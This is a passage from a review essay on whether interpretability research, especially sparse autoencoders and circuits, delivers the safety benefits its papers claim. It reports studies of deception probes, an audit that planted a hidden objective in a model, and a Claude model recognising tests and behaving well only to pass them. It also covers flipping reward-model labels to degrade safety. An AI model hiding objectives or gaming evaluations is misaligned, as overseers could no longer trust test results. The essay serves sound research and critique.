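These examples suggest why experiments match some motives more easily than others. Conmy and colleagues promised to save researchers manual work, which they could test on a small model with a known circuit. Deception is much harder to test, because researchers need a model that deceives, a way to tell when it does, and some assurance that the example resembles the cases they worry about. Broad safety motives fall in between, because toxic or biased output is visible in what the model writes. Counting matches would therefore tend to favour papers with modest introductions. Conmy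 and colleagues would have scored worse if they had moved the safety passage from their impact statement to the first page, even with the same experiments.

### Concrete and validated actions

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose two scales that cover similar ground. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings inform decisions aimed at something other than interpretability, such as how to train a model or when to trust its answer. The first scale, concreteness, measures how precisely the researchers specify the action. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" is near the bottom, and exact instructions for implementing a change are at the top. The second, validation, measures how well they have shown that the action is useful, from an untested idea to systematic evidence of benefits outside interpretability.

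Orgad and colleagues place the names circuit and ACDC low on both scales, as groundwork that others could build on. Proposals for using interpretability to verify scientific models can be concrete but not yet validated. The research they place high on both scales includes methods for editing facts in a model, some based on SAEs; Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude; and a study that extracted new chess concepts from the chess-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. The chess study didn't use SAEs or circuits, but it shows what a complete chain looks like when the motive is discovery and the test is whether people learn something.

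A paper can score well on both scales without testing its stated motive. Orgad and colleagues count better performance as well as safety, so a paper could cite deception as its motive and still score well by making a classifier more accurate. Conversely, Merullo and colleagues ran experiments that closely match their scientific motive, but they offer no method that a developer could use.

At least one reviewer explicitly flagged the work as insufficiently actionable in 21.8% of the papers submitted to an ICML 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. This probably understates the problem in the field as a whole, because these researchers had chosen a workshop on that topic. The figure also depends on the number of reviewers per paper. If each paper had three reviewers working independently, a reviewer would need to raise the objection only about 8% of the time to produce it. Reviewers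 may also have found a paper vague without writing so.

A workshop reviewer who raises no objection hasn't verified that anyone could use the results. The remaining 78.2% of papers therefore may not work in practice, and that figure doesn't support Gemini's classification of 76% of explainability papers as having a downstream impact, although the two numbers look similar.

Orgad and colleagues are most critical of how often researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They want researchers to ask, for example, whether steering with SAEs makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably than a well-chosen prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. The benchmark MIB, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, gives researchers a common way to compare methods for locating circuits and causal variables. Authors who want to repair a method need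 such comparisons. But when authors cite oversight as their motive, outperforming another circuit method doesn't show whether an overseer needs circuits at all.

Conference rules may explain some of the missing comparisons. Orgad and colleagues argue that reviewers can accept a paper purely for the novelty of its method, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Authors then have little to gain from an experiment in which a simple prompt might outperform their method. The argument is plausible, but Orgad and colleagues offer no data on how reviewers treat papers with and without such comparisons.

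### When wording goes further than the method

Two studies from 2026 examine a mismatch between what researchers did and how they describe what they found. This is separate from whether the experiments serve the stated motive. A researcher might open a paper with the need to detect deception, train a probe to recognise positive film reviews, and report only that the probe was 85% accurate. That claim fits the method, even though the experiment doesn't address deception. Another might test a probe on real examples of deception, compare it with simpler monitors, and then write that the model "encodes" deception at layer 12. That experiment serves the motive, but a probe can't support such strong wording.

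*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* measures the gap between wording and method with a three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Level | Question | Typical methods | Wording at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B go together? | Probes; recording when a feature activates | "predicts", "activates on" |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Activation patching; switching off components; steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
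| Counterfactual | In this particular case, would B have been different if A had been? | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "the circuit" |

Evidence of an association can't establish the effect of an intervention, and neither kind of evidence can establish a counterfactual claim. If a probe on a model's activations predicts whether the model will refuse a request, that is an association. If changing those activations makes the model refuse more often, that is evidence from an intervention, at least for the prompts tested. The claim that a particular jailbreak would have failed if a certain activation had been different requires counterfactual evidence.

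Joshi and colleagues applied the ladder to 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models. They numbered the levels 1 to 3 and gave each claim one number for its method and another for its wording:

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{wording level} - \text{method level})$$

When a researcher trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" grammar, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. When a researcher uses activation patching and claims to have found "the circuit", the gap is 1, because patching doesn't rule out other circuits that would do the same job.

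One claim was purely conceptual, which left 185 to score. The wording of 99 of them (53.5%, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%) can be read as claiming more than the method supports. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23 (12.4%). The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to be the cause. The average rate was highest in circuit discovery papers (64%) and lowest in applied work (35%), though these groups contained only 16 and 7 papers.

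The study is a pilot, and its headline figure is less certain than its interval shows. Joshi and colleagues picked papers to cover the main methods, not at random, so the interval doesn't apply to the whole field. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the initial coding under human oversight. When the researchers gave the same claims to seven language models with a fixed set of instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the seven, and this time it found a gap in only 41.9%. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, just below the standard of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance.

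The rate of gaps depends heavily on how a few common words are read. "The circuit" may mean only "the circuit we found", and the rate fell to 47.0% when the researchers stopped counting gaps that rested solely on conventional phrases like this. "Encodes" is a harder case because the coding rules treat it as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. By the checklist, the researcher with the grammar probe has no gap.

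The rules also deliberately ignored hedging, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", because the aim was to measure what a hurried reader might take away, not what the authors believed. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The safest conclusion is that about half of the claims in these papers use words that an outsider could take too strongly. That matters for safety if the outsider is deciding whether to rely on a monitor. But the study didn't record why the authors did their research, so it can't show whether papers with a safety motive have larger gaps than others.

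### Unstated assumptions

The smaller study examines whether researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. If patching a head changes a model's answer, concluding that the model normally uses that head to produce the answer assumes, among other things, that the patch didn't activate a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. Economists conventionally list such assumptions next to a causal claim, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should do the same.

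They audited ten papers, including those on the names circuit and ACDC, and found that:

- none had a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed some of them
- none had a test that could have shown a core assumption to be false, although three had a partial check
- five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and three more did so in part

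The two papers that kept the questions apart were both critiques of existing methods. One of the five that didn't was a NeurIPS 2024 paper by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda on transcoders, which are related to SAEs. According to the audit, it discussed some of its assumptions but tested none of them.

Lin and Liu disclose that they picked the ten papers to illustrate their argument and that only one person coded them, and they don't present the counts as estimates for the field. At least one of the codes is debatable. The audit lists completeness as an assumption behind the names circuit and records no test of it. But Wang and colleagues did test completeness and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, so their readers were warned that it might leave something out, even without a section on assumptions.

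Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders. Again they found no section on assumptions, but this adds almost no evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would rarely reveal whether such a section exists. The coders also disagreed a good deal on whether a paper used a score in place of an assumption. The count was 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how the researchers settled the disagreements.

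The argument for stating assumptions is stronger than these counts suggest, because later experiments have shown that some of the assumptions fail. Lin and Liu cite Patrick Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Anyone who planned to watch for deception with a single SAE feature would need to know whether that feature appears only at certain dictionary sizes.

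## What happened when the methods were tested on safety tasks?

SAEs have usually done worse than simpler methods when researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. Ordinary probes were better at detecting harmful requests and deceptive answers, and prompting was better at steering models. SAEs have been more useful for finding flaws in datasets and suggesting what to investigate, although simpler methods have since matched some of those results. Nearly all of these tests were of SAEs rather than circuits.

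### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a safety problem and posted the results as informal research notes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a probe that detects harmful user requests, even when they include a jailbreak absent from the probe's training data.

Probes built on SAE features were expected to have an advantage over ordinary probes. An ordinary probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features is less able to do this. If those features match the concepts the model uses, the probe should also keep working on new kinds of prompts.

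The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmful requests harmless.

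The team scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe based on the single best SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With somewhere between 5 and 20 features, SAE probes were almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

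The original SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, so the team trained them further on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap. The SAEs also discarded relevant information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's AUROC on the new prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the further-trained SAE. A fall from 0.999 to about 0.95 means the probe misranks about one pair of prompts in 20 instead of one in 1,000.

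The ordinary probe did so well that an SAE probe could at best have tied with it. The team would have counted a near-tie as a success, but the SAE probes did not come that close.

SAEs did help earlier in the project. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the correction.

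### Would a perfect SAE have done better?

Smith and colleagues aren't sure why the SAE probes performed worse. The SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned distorted versions of them, which better training could fix. But "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case it would be hard to detect even with a perfect SAE.

Sam Marks, who had worked on a test of SAEs for auditing, argued in the comments that the experiment gives little evidence about whether SAEs break activations into the right concepts. He thought it instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Another commenter pointed out that an SAE probe can use only the information that the SAE preserves, while an ordinary probe can use all the information in the activations and is trained on examples of exactly the concept the researchers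 want.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that if usefulness is the argument for SAEs, they should be useful for a task like this one. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts, but much stronger evidence against using them to monitor a harm that people can already label. The result was one of several reasons the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Marks is more hopeful about cases where suitable labels don't exist. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to every question in training. It may be reporting what it believes, or it may be telling its evaluators what they believe. If those beliefs agree on every example, a probe trained on labelled data can't learn the difference, but a person might be able to tell by reading the features. One commenter doubted that this problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating data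 as into interpretability.

Marks and colleagues tried something similar in 2024 with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They traced a circuit made of SAE features and removed the features related to gender, without needing labelled examples that isolated gender. This is one of the few tests of circuits on a broadly safety-related problem. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that the method would work on harder ones, but he still thinks the general argument holds.

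### SAE probes on 113 datasets

One task can't show whether SAE probes are useful in general. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, ICML 2025) made a much wider comparison. Its lead authors were at MIT and did the work in the MATS programme, so they are affiliated with the safety field through their training.

The researchers collected 113 datasets, most of them unrelated to safety. Probes predicted, for example, whether a headline had made the front page, whether a sentence was grammatical, or whether an athlete played basketball. The study therefore tests a tool that overseers might use rather than testing oversight directly. The researchers ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the most important ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

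The comparison imitated a practitioner's choice of method. For each dataset, the researchers trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, picked the best on validation data, and measured its performance on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test performance because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck.

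They then made the conditions harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or mislabelling up to half of the examples. Overseers could easily face the same problems, since real examples of dangerous behaviour are rare and often ambiguous. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

The ordinary probe also usually did better on eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts. For example, one SAE feature identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the measure DeepMind used. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't activate on the French phrase. A monitor with this weakness could miss a harmful request in another language.

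These results conflict with an earlier report by Anthropic researchers, who found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse related to biology. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that Anthropic compared SAEs against too weak a baseline. The SAE probe used the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in a prompt, and the ordinary probe used the highest value of each neuron. Single neurons rarely mean much, so their highest values summarize a prompt poorly.

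Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes each feature's highest value across all tokens and compared them with ordinary probes that read only the last token. The SAE probes did better on 19.6% of the datasets, up from 2.2% when they also read only the last token. The rate fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes had a better way of combining tokens. These percentages are consistent with 9, 1 and 4 datasets out of 46, so the exact rates depend on a handful of cases. The researchers couldn't obtain Anthropic's data, which may have been a genuine exception.

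Newer SAE designs didn't change the overall result. The researchers tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in performance that wasn't statistically significant. They also cite work by Jack Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets, although the ordinary probes in that work were also limited to a single token.

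As at DeepMind, SAEs were most useful for finding problems in the data. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and when it disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar dataset, the labels were often wrong. On sentences that a panel of three language models judged mislabelled, this feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe. But the ordinary probe could also point to suspicious labels, so finding the problem didn't require an SAE. In a LessWrong post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted SAEs to win, but the improvements kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

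### Steering with features, prompts and fine-tuning

In *AxBench* (ICML 2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the research group Pr(AI)²R, compared ways to detect concepts and steer models. They open their abstract by calling fine-grained steering essential for safety and reliability. But the benchmark uses general concepts, not dangerous behaviours, so the results bear on safety only indirectly.

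In the steering test, a model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and each method tries to bring a given concept into the answer. Another language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

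An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. A method therefore can't get a high score by mentioning baseball so often that the poem stops making sense.

Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, with SAEs far behind. SAEs weren't competitive at detecting concepts either. One of the best detection methods simply subtracts the model's average activation on text without the concept from its average on text with it.

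Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, a preprint from the Technical University of Denmark, argue that this comparison was unfair to SAEs. They suspected that the features' labels, written by a language model, were poor. They instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, kept up to 50 of the best matches that passed their other checks, and used those features to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

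After Jørgensen and Hansen changed how they chose and labelled features, SAEs came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute. When they tested 100 random features with the existing labels, the results were about as poor as those in AxBench. The improvement therefore seems to come from choosing and labelling features better.

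Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA is less secure, because they didn't run LoRA on the new topics. Those topics had simpler labels than the ones in AxBench, and prompting, too, scored higher on them than on AxBench's. Prompting still outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen say this comparison may seem unfair because the model was trained to follow prompts, but that doesn't matter to a developer who needs safer output, as long as prompting works. They also describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

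Their impact statement mentions safety auditing and alignment research as possible uses, but they tested neither. Kantamneni and colleagues cite more direct evidence on a safety task from a 2024 study, in which Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget information about biological weapons by holding the relevant SAE features at fixed values. This was less effective than existing methods.

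### Deception and hidden objectives

Deception is the hardest of these problems to test and matters most for the narrow safety motive. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, explain why researchers would want to look inside a model. A model that hides an objective during testing can give the same answers as a model that never had one. If so, testing the answers cannot show that the objective is absent.

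Ordinary probes have also done well at detecting deception. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them to separate honest from strategically deceptive answers. Seth and Sankarapu give the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, depending on the scenario. The probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Apollo also tried SAE probes, and Smith and colleagues note that these did worse.

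A false-positive rate of 1% would still be a problem for a monitor that checks every answer. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 97% of deceptive answers would flag about 97 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones in every 100,000. People would have to review all of these flags, and only about one in 11 would be correct.

Another way to look for deception is to check whether an SAE feature labelled "deception" activates. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested whether such features respond when models lie. Seth and Sankarapu cite the results for automatically labelled deception features as evidence against SAEs. A feature may get this label because it activates on text about lying, even if it doesn't activate when the model itself lies.

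The best-known positive result comes from an auditing exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. One group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and separate teams tried to discover it. The auditors had no labelled examples of the problem, so this exercise, unlike the harmful-intent test, resembles the situation that safety researchers worry about.

According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. This comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed, because the teams also differed in their access to data. Marks, who worked on the exercise, says that semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact words, also worked well for finding the objective. He concludes that interpretability is needed less often than he had believed. The exercise shows that auditors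 can find a hidden objective with tools that include SAEs, but not that they need SAEs.

A DeepMind researcher who replied to Marks agreed that methods that don't look inside a model can answer many questions about its behaviour today, but thought this might change. Searching the training data would also help little if the undesirable objective had no obvious source there, or if the auditor were an outsider who couldn't see the data.

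Outside auditors are unlikely to be able to use SAEs either, because they would need the model's weights and activations, which developers rarely share. Anthropic has analysed Claude's internal activations during a safety audit, but it had full access to the model. Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, want developers to give outside evaluators more evidence of this kind. They recommend ordinary probes, activation patching (the main tool of circuit research), and comparisons of a model before and after training. Their list doesn't include SAEs.

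### Finding harmful data for reward models

SAEs showed their clearest advantage over simpler methods in research on reward models. These models score a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer is better. If the labels favour harmful answers, the chatbot may learn to give them.

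In *SAFER*, a preprint from the University of Science and Technology of China, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to find which pairs of preferred and rejected answers matter most for safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs, starting from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They then trained an SAE on each reward model's activations and looked for features whose activity differed greatly between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated the strongest candidates for relevance to safety, and 32 received the top rating.

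To check whether these features were important, the researchers deliberately damaged the training data. They ranked the pairs by the activity of the 32 features, swapped the labels on the top few percent, and trained a new reward model. They compared this with swapping labels at random and with swapping the pairs that the original reward model had scored furthest apart. With 5% of labels swapped, the smaller model's scores on a standard benchmark were:

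| Pairs with swapped labels | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| Random pairs | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| Pairs with the largest difference in reward | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| Pairs chosen with SAE features | 71.76 | 91.34 |

Of the three methods, only the SAE features identified pairs that mattered for safety but not for ordinary conversation. Even swapping 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the safety score to 83.11. This is good evidence that the features are related to safety. Attackers could also use the method, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

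The researchers also tried to make the reward models safer by removing the lowest-ranked pairs, but the gains were much smaller. Removing 4% of the pairs raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.30 to 94.20 and the larger one's from 94.86 to 96.46. Removing pairs at random gave the smaller model scores from 91.22 to 92.97, so an improvement of about two points isn't far outside the range chance can produce.

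In the main comparison, the SAE method had the highest safety score at all five removal rates for both models, which would be unlikely if the method made no difference. But the tables give two different scores for the SAE method with 8% of pairs removed, 93.38 and 92.86 for the smaller model and 95.95 and 94.83 for the larger one. If the lower scores are correct, the reward-based method was slightly ahead for the smaller model, with 92.99, and almost level for the larger one, with 94.81.

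Shi and colleagues cite the safety of language models as their motivation, and unlike most of the work on steering, their experiments measure it. They used GPT-4o to rate the features but didn't try the most obvious alternative, which was to have it rate the pairs directly. Their results therefore show that SAEs beat two simple methods, but not that SAEs are the best way to clean up such data.

### Do SAEs find the features that are there?

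Many of these disappointing results would make sense if SAEs miss most of the features in a model. Researchers can't check this directly in a real language model because nobody knows what its true features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from ICML 2026, therefore uses artificial data built from known features. Three of the four SAE designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data, a fairly good score on the usual measure of success.

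These percentages don't apply directly to real activations, which may be harder or easier to decompose than artificial data. The study also compares SAEs with random baselines on real models. Seth and Sankarapu cite research of this kind as evidence that SAEs can fail to beat random baselines on practical tasks.

The missing features matter most for enumerative safety, which Cunningham and colleagues hoped for, because it needs a complete list of features. They matter less to Marks, who never expected such a list and regards SAEs as a sophisticated way to cluster a model's activations. He argues that if vague and approximate interpretability isn't useful, detailed and accurate interpretability probably won't be either.

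### Which promised uses have researchers tried?

Researchers have now tried several of the uses that authors mention in their introductions:

| Promised use | Who tested it | How SAEs did |
|---|---|---|
| Detect harmful requests | Google DeepMind | Worse than ordinary probes |
| Detect deception | Apollo Research | Worse than ordinary probes |
| Control what a model writes | Stanford and Pr(AI)²R; Technical University of Denmark | Worse than prompting; close to fine-tuning with better labels |
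| Find a hidden objective | Anthropic | Part of a successful audit, but searching the training data also worked well |
| Clean up safety training data | University of Science and Technology of China | Slightly better than two simple methods |
| List every feature to guarantee safety | No full test | Too many missing features on artificial data |

The results give some support to the claim that looking inside a model could help people oversee it, but most of the evidence comes from probes. A model's activations contain information about harm and deception, and a simple probe can often read it. For SAEs, the safety case now depends mainly on problems that nobody has labelled or thought of yet. These are also the hardest problems to test fairly, because researchers have to plant a problem before anyone can find it.

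Few experiments have tested whether circuit analysis helps with safety. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Too few circuit experiments have examined such failures to settle the question for circuits.

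## Does a gap between motive and experiment matter?

An untested safety motive does little harm in a single paper. It matters more when funders or developers rely on it, or when a line of research continues for years without anyone testing the motive. Critics want researchers to test such motives much sooner, and some doubt that the tests would succeed. Defenders reply that researchers have to build tools before they can apply them, and often can't tell in advance which will be useful.

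### Can safety claims mislead funders and readers?

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Ren and colleagues suspected that many "safety" benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is.

To check, they combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into one capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. With *m* models and no ties, it is

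$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capabilities rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings are identical.

Two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated highly with capabilities. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades chat answers, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these tests and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues show that this is possible, but not how often companies do it or whether anyone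 believes them. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

These numbers don't apply to SAE and circuit papers. The method needs a safety score for each of many models, whereas interpretability researchers usually study a few models and score the SAE or circuit. An SAE paper with an untested safety motive may also be irrelevant to safety without making models more capable. An equivalent study would test whether SAEs with better reconstruction scores also do better on safety tasks. The comparison of eight SAE designs by Kantamneni and colleagues comes close, but most of its tasks were unrelated to safety.

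Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be distinct from capabilities, even though researchers had plausible arguments for each. An introduction that connects SAEs to deception in two sentences relies on the same kind of argument.

Authors can reply that other researchers know the difference between a hope and a finding. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, called their most ambitious safety goal a dream. No one seems to have shown, either, that funders award grants based on papers' introductions.

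People outside the field are easier to mislead, especially about results. Barez and colleagues imagine a developer who examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and decides that the model is safe, even though the circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers report how much they examined, for example, that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of influence scores.

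Barez and colleagues also worry that interpretability could draw money away from safeguards that would help sooner. They want funders to estimate how much a large investment would improve safety compared with the alternatives. Funders have little basis for that estimate when a paper's experiments don't test its safety motive.

### Should researchers show what their findings make possible?

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by whether it leads people to decisions they would not have made without it. They blame both reviewers' preference for novel methods and the lack of a clear signal of success. Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to outperform earlier ones on established benchmarks, but interpretability has no comparable standard.

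They also think practical tests lead to better science. Suppose a researcher claims to have found the component that causes a fault. If a developer uses that finding to fix the fault without damaging anything else, the finding is less likely to be an artefact of the method.

Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what the methods are for. They want researchers to state their objectives explicitly and make claims that evidence could refute. The claim that a method "helps an auditor find a planted objective faster than searching the training data" would meet this standard, but "supports oversight" would not.

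One objection is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep-learning researchers knew which experiments had worked because they could see their models' predictions improve, while explainability researchers often can't tell whether theirs have worked.

Both groups make exceptions. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work imperative for the field and don't expect every paper to have an immediate use. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods presented as giving useful explanations to particular people, and not research on model internals done for scientific understanding.

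These exceptions make a paper's stated motive more important. Merullo and colleagues asked whether circuits carry over between tasks, so they would not owe readers a safety experiment. If their paper had opened with a paragraph on deception, readers could reasonably have expected such an experiment. But authors could satisfy a strict reviewer just by deleting that paragraph, which would make introductions more accurate without adding any safety tests. Funding the tests, or giving them more credit at conferences, would address the gap more directly.

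### Is this the wrong approach to safety?

More tests would help only if the methods have a reasonable chance of passing them. Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability researchers are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make one of the fullest cases for scepticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, also worked on the safetywashing study.

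They argue that AI models are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions and can't be explained by any single part. Meteorologists don't track every molecule to predict the weather, and psychologists don't explain decisions neuron by neuron. A large model may take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a much simpler model could presumably do the same job.

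A shorter explanation has to leave something out, and it tends to leave out the unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the danger is often in these cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla handled one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, the components they had found explained less of the model's performance. Other researchers found that saliency maps of images barely changed when they randomised layers of the network. Hendrycks and Hiscott count SAEs as a more recent disappointment. They would spend less on mechanistic work and more on representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, so he isn't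 a neutral judge of it.

Circuit researchers deliberately set their work apart from saliency maps, so the failure of those maps is weak evidence against circuits. The two approaches also overlap. In a comment on the article, a reader reports that 13 of 15 individual SAE features in a small model had almost no effect on its predictions, but three groups of features that activated together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is an informal result from one model, but it suggests that SAEs can also help researchers find larger patterns.

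The compression argument is strongest against complete explanations of a model. A short account of why a model refuses a request can leave out how it translates French. But a guarantee that a model will never deceive anyone has to cover unusual cases, so the argument is a serious problem for enumerative safety, the hope of listing every feature.

Some researchers agree about the unusual cases but draw the opposite conclusion. Barez and colleagues describe an "ambitious" school, represented by Leo Gao, which holds that researchers need a much fuller account because partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short, and he proposes starting with lenient measures of progress and tightening them as the methods improve.

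If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, the gap between motive and experiment won't close with time, and it would be a mistake to keep promising safety benefits. But the poor results so far are also what one would expect if Gao is right that the project is unfinished. Only a record of improvement on stricter tests could distinguish between the two views.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

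Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim for near-complete explanations of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, explains why the team gave this up as its main goal. The team now starts from a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, then chooses a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem that researchers can work on with today's models.

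In the post's main example, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found none. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a prompt suggesting a test with those on a prompt suggesting a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

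The experiment addressed the stated problem directly, although the researchers couldn't fully explain how the model recognised tests, and SAEs did no better than the simple steering method. Changing a model's activations can have side effects, so researchers have to check that any bad behaviour comes from the model no longer suspecting a test.

The team's experience with SAEs shows how putting off such experiments can slow research. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that he learned little in the first half of 2024, while the team was trying to improve reconstruction. Nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned much more once it tried SAEs on particular tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. This is one team's judgement in hindsight, but the team had good reason to want SAEs to succeed.

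Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches a model only if the model writes "I should lie now" could score highly on a benchmark but miss every carefully planned deception. Google DeepMind therefore recommends asking whether success on the task would be evidence of progress on the larger problem.

The team still lets its researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally two weeks. They then look for a task that could show whether they have found anything real. The team thinks people should also judge ambitious work by its practical results, though it doesn't want that work to stop. It acknowledges that its urgency depends partly on wanting research to produce useful results within about ten years.

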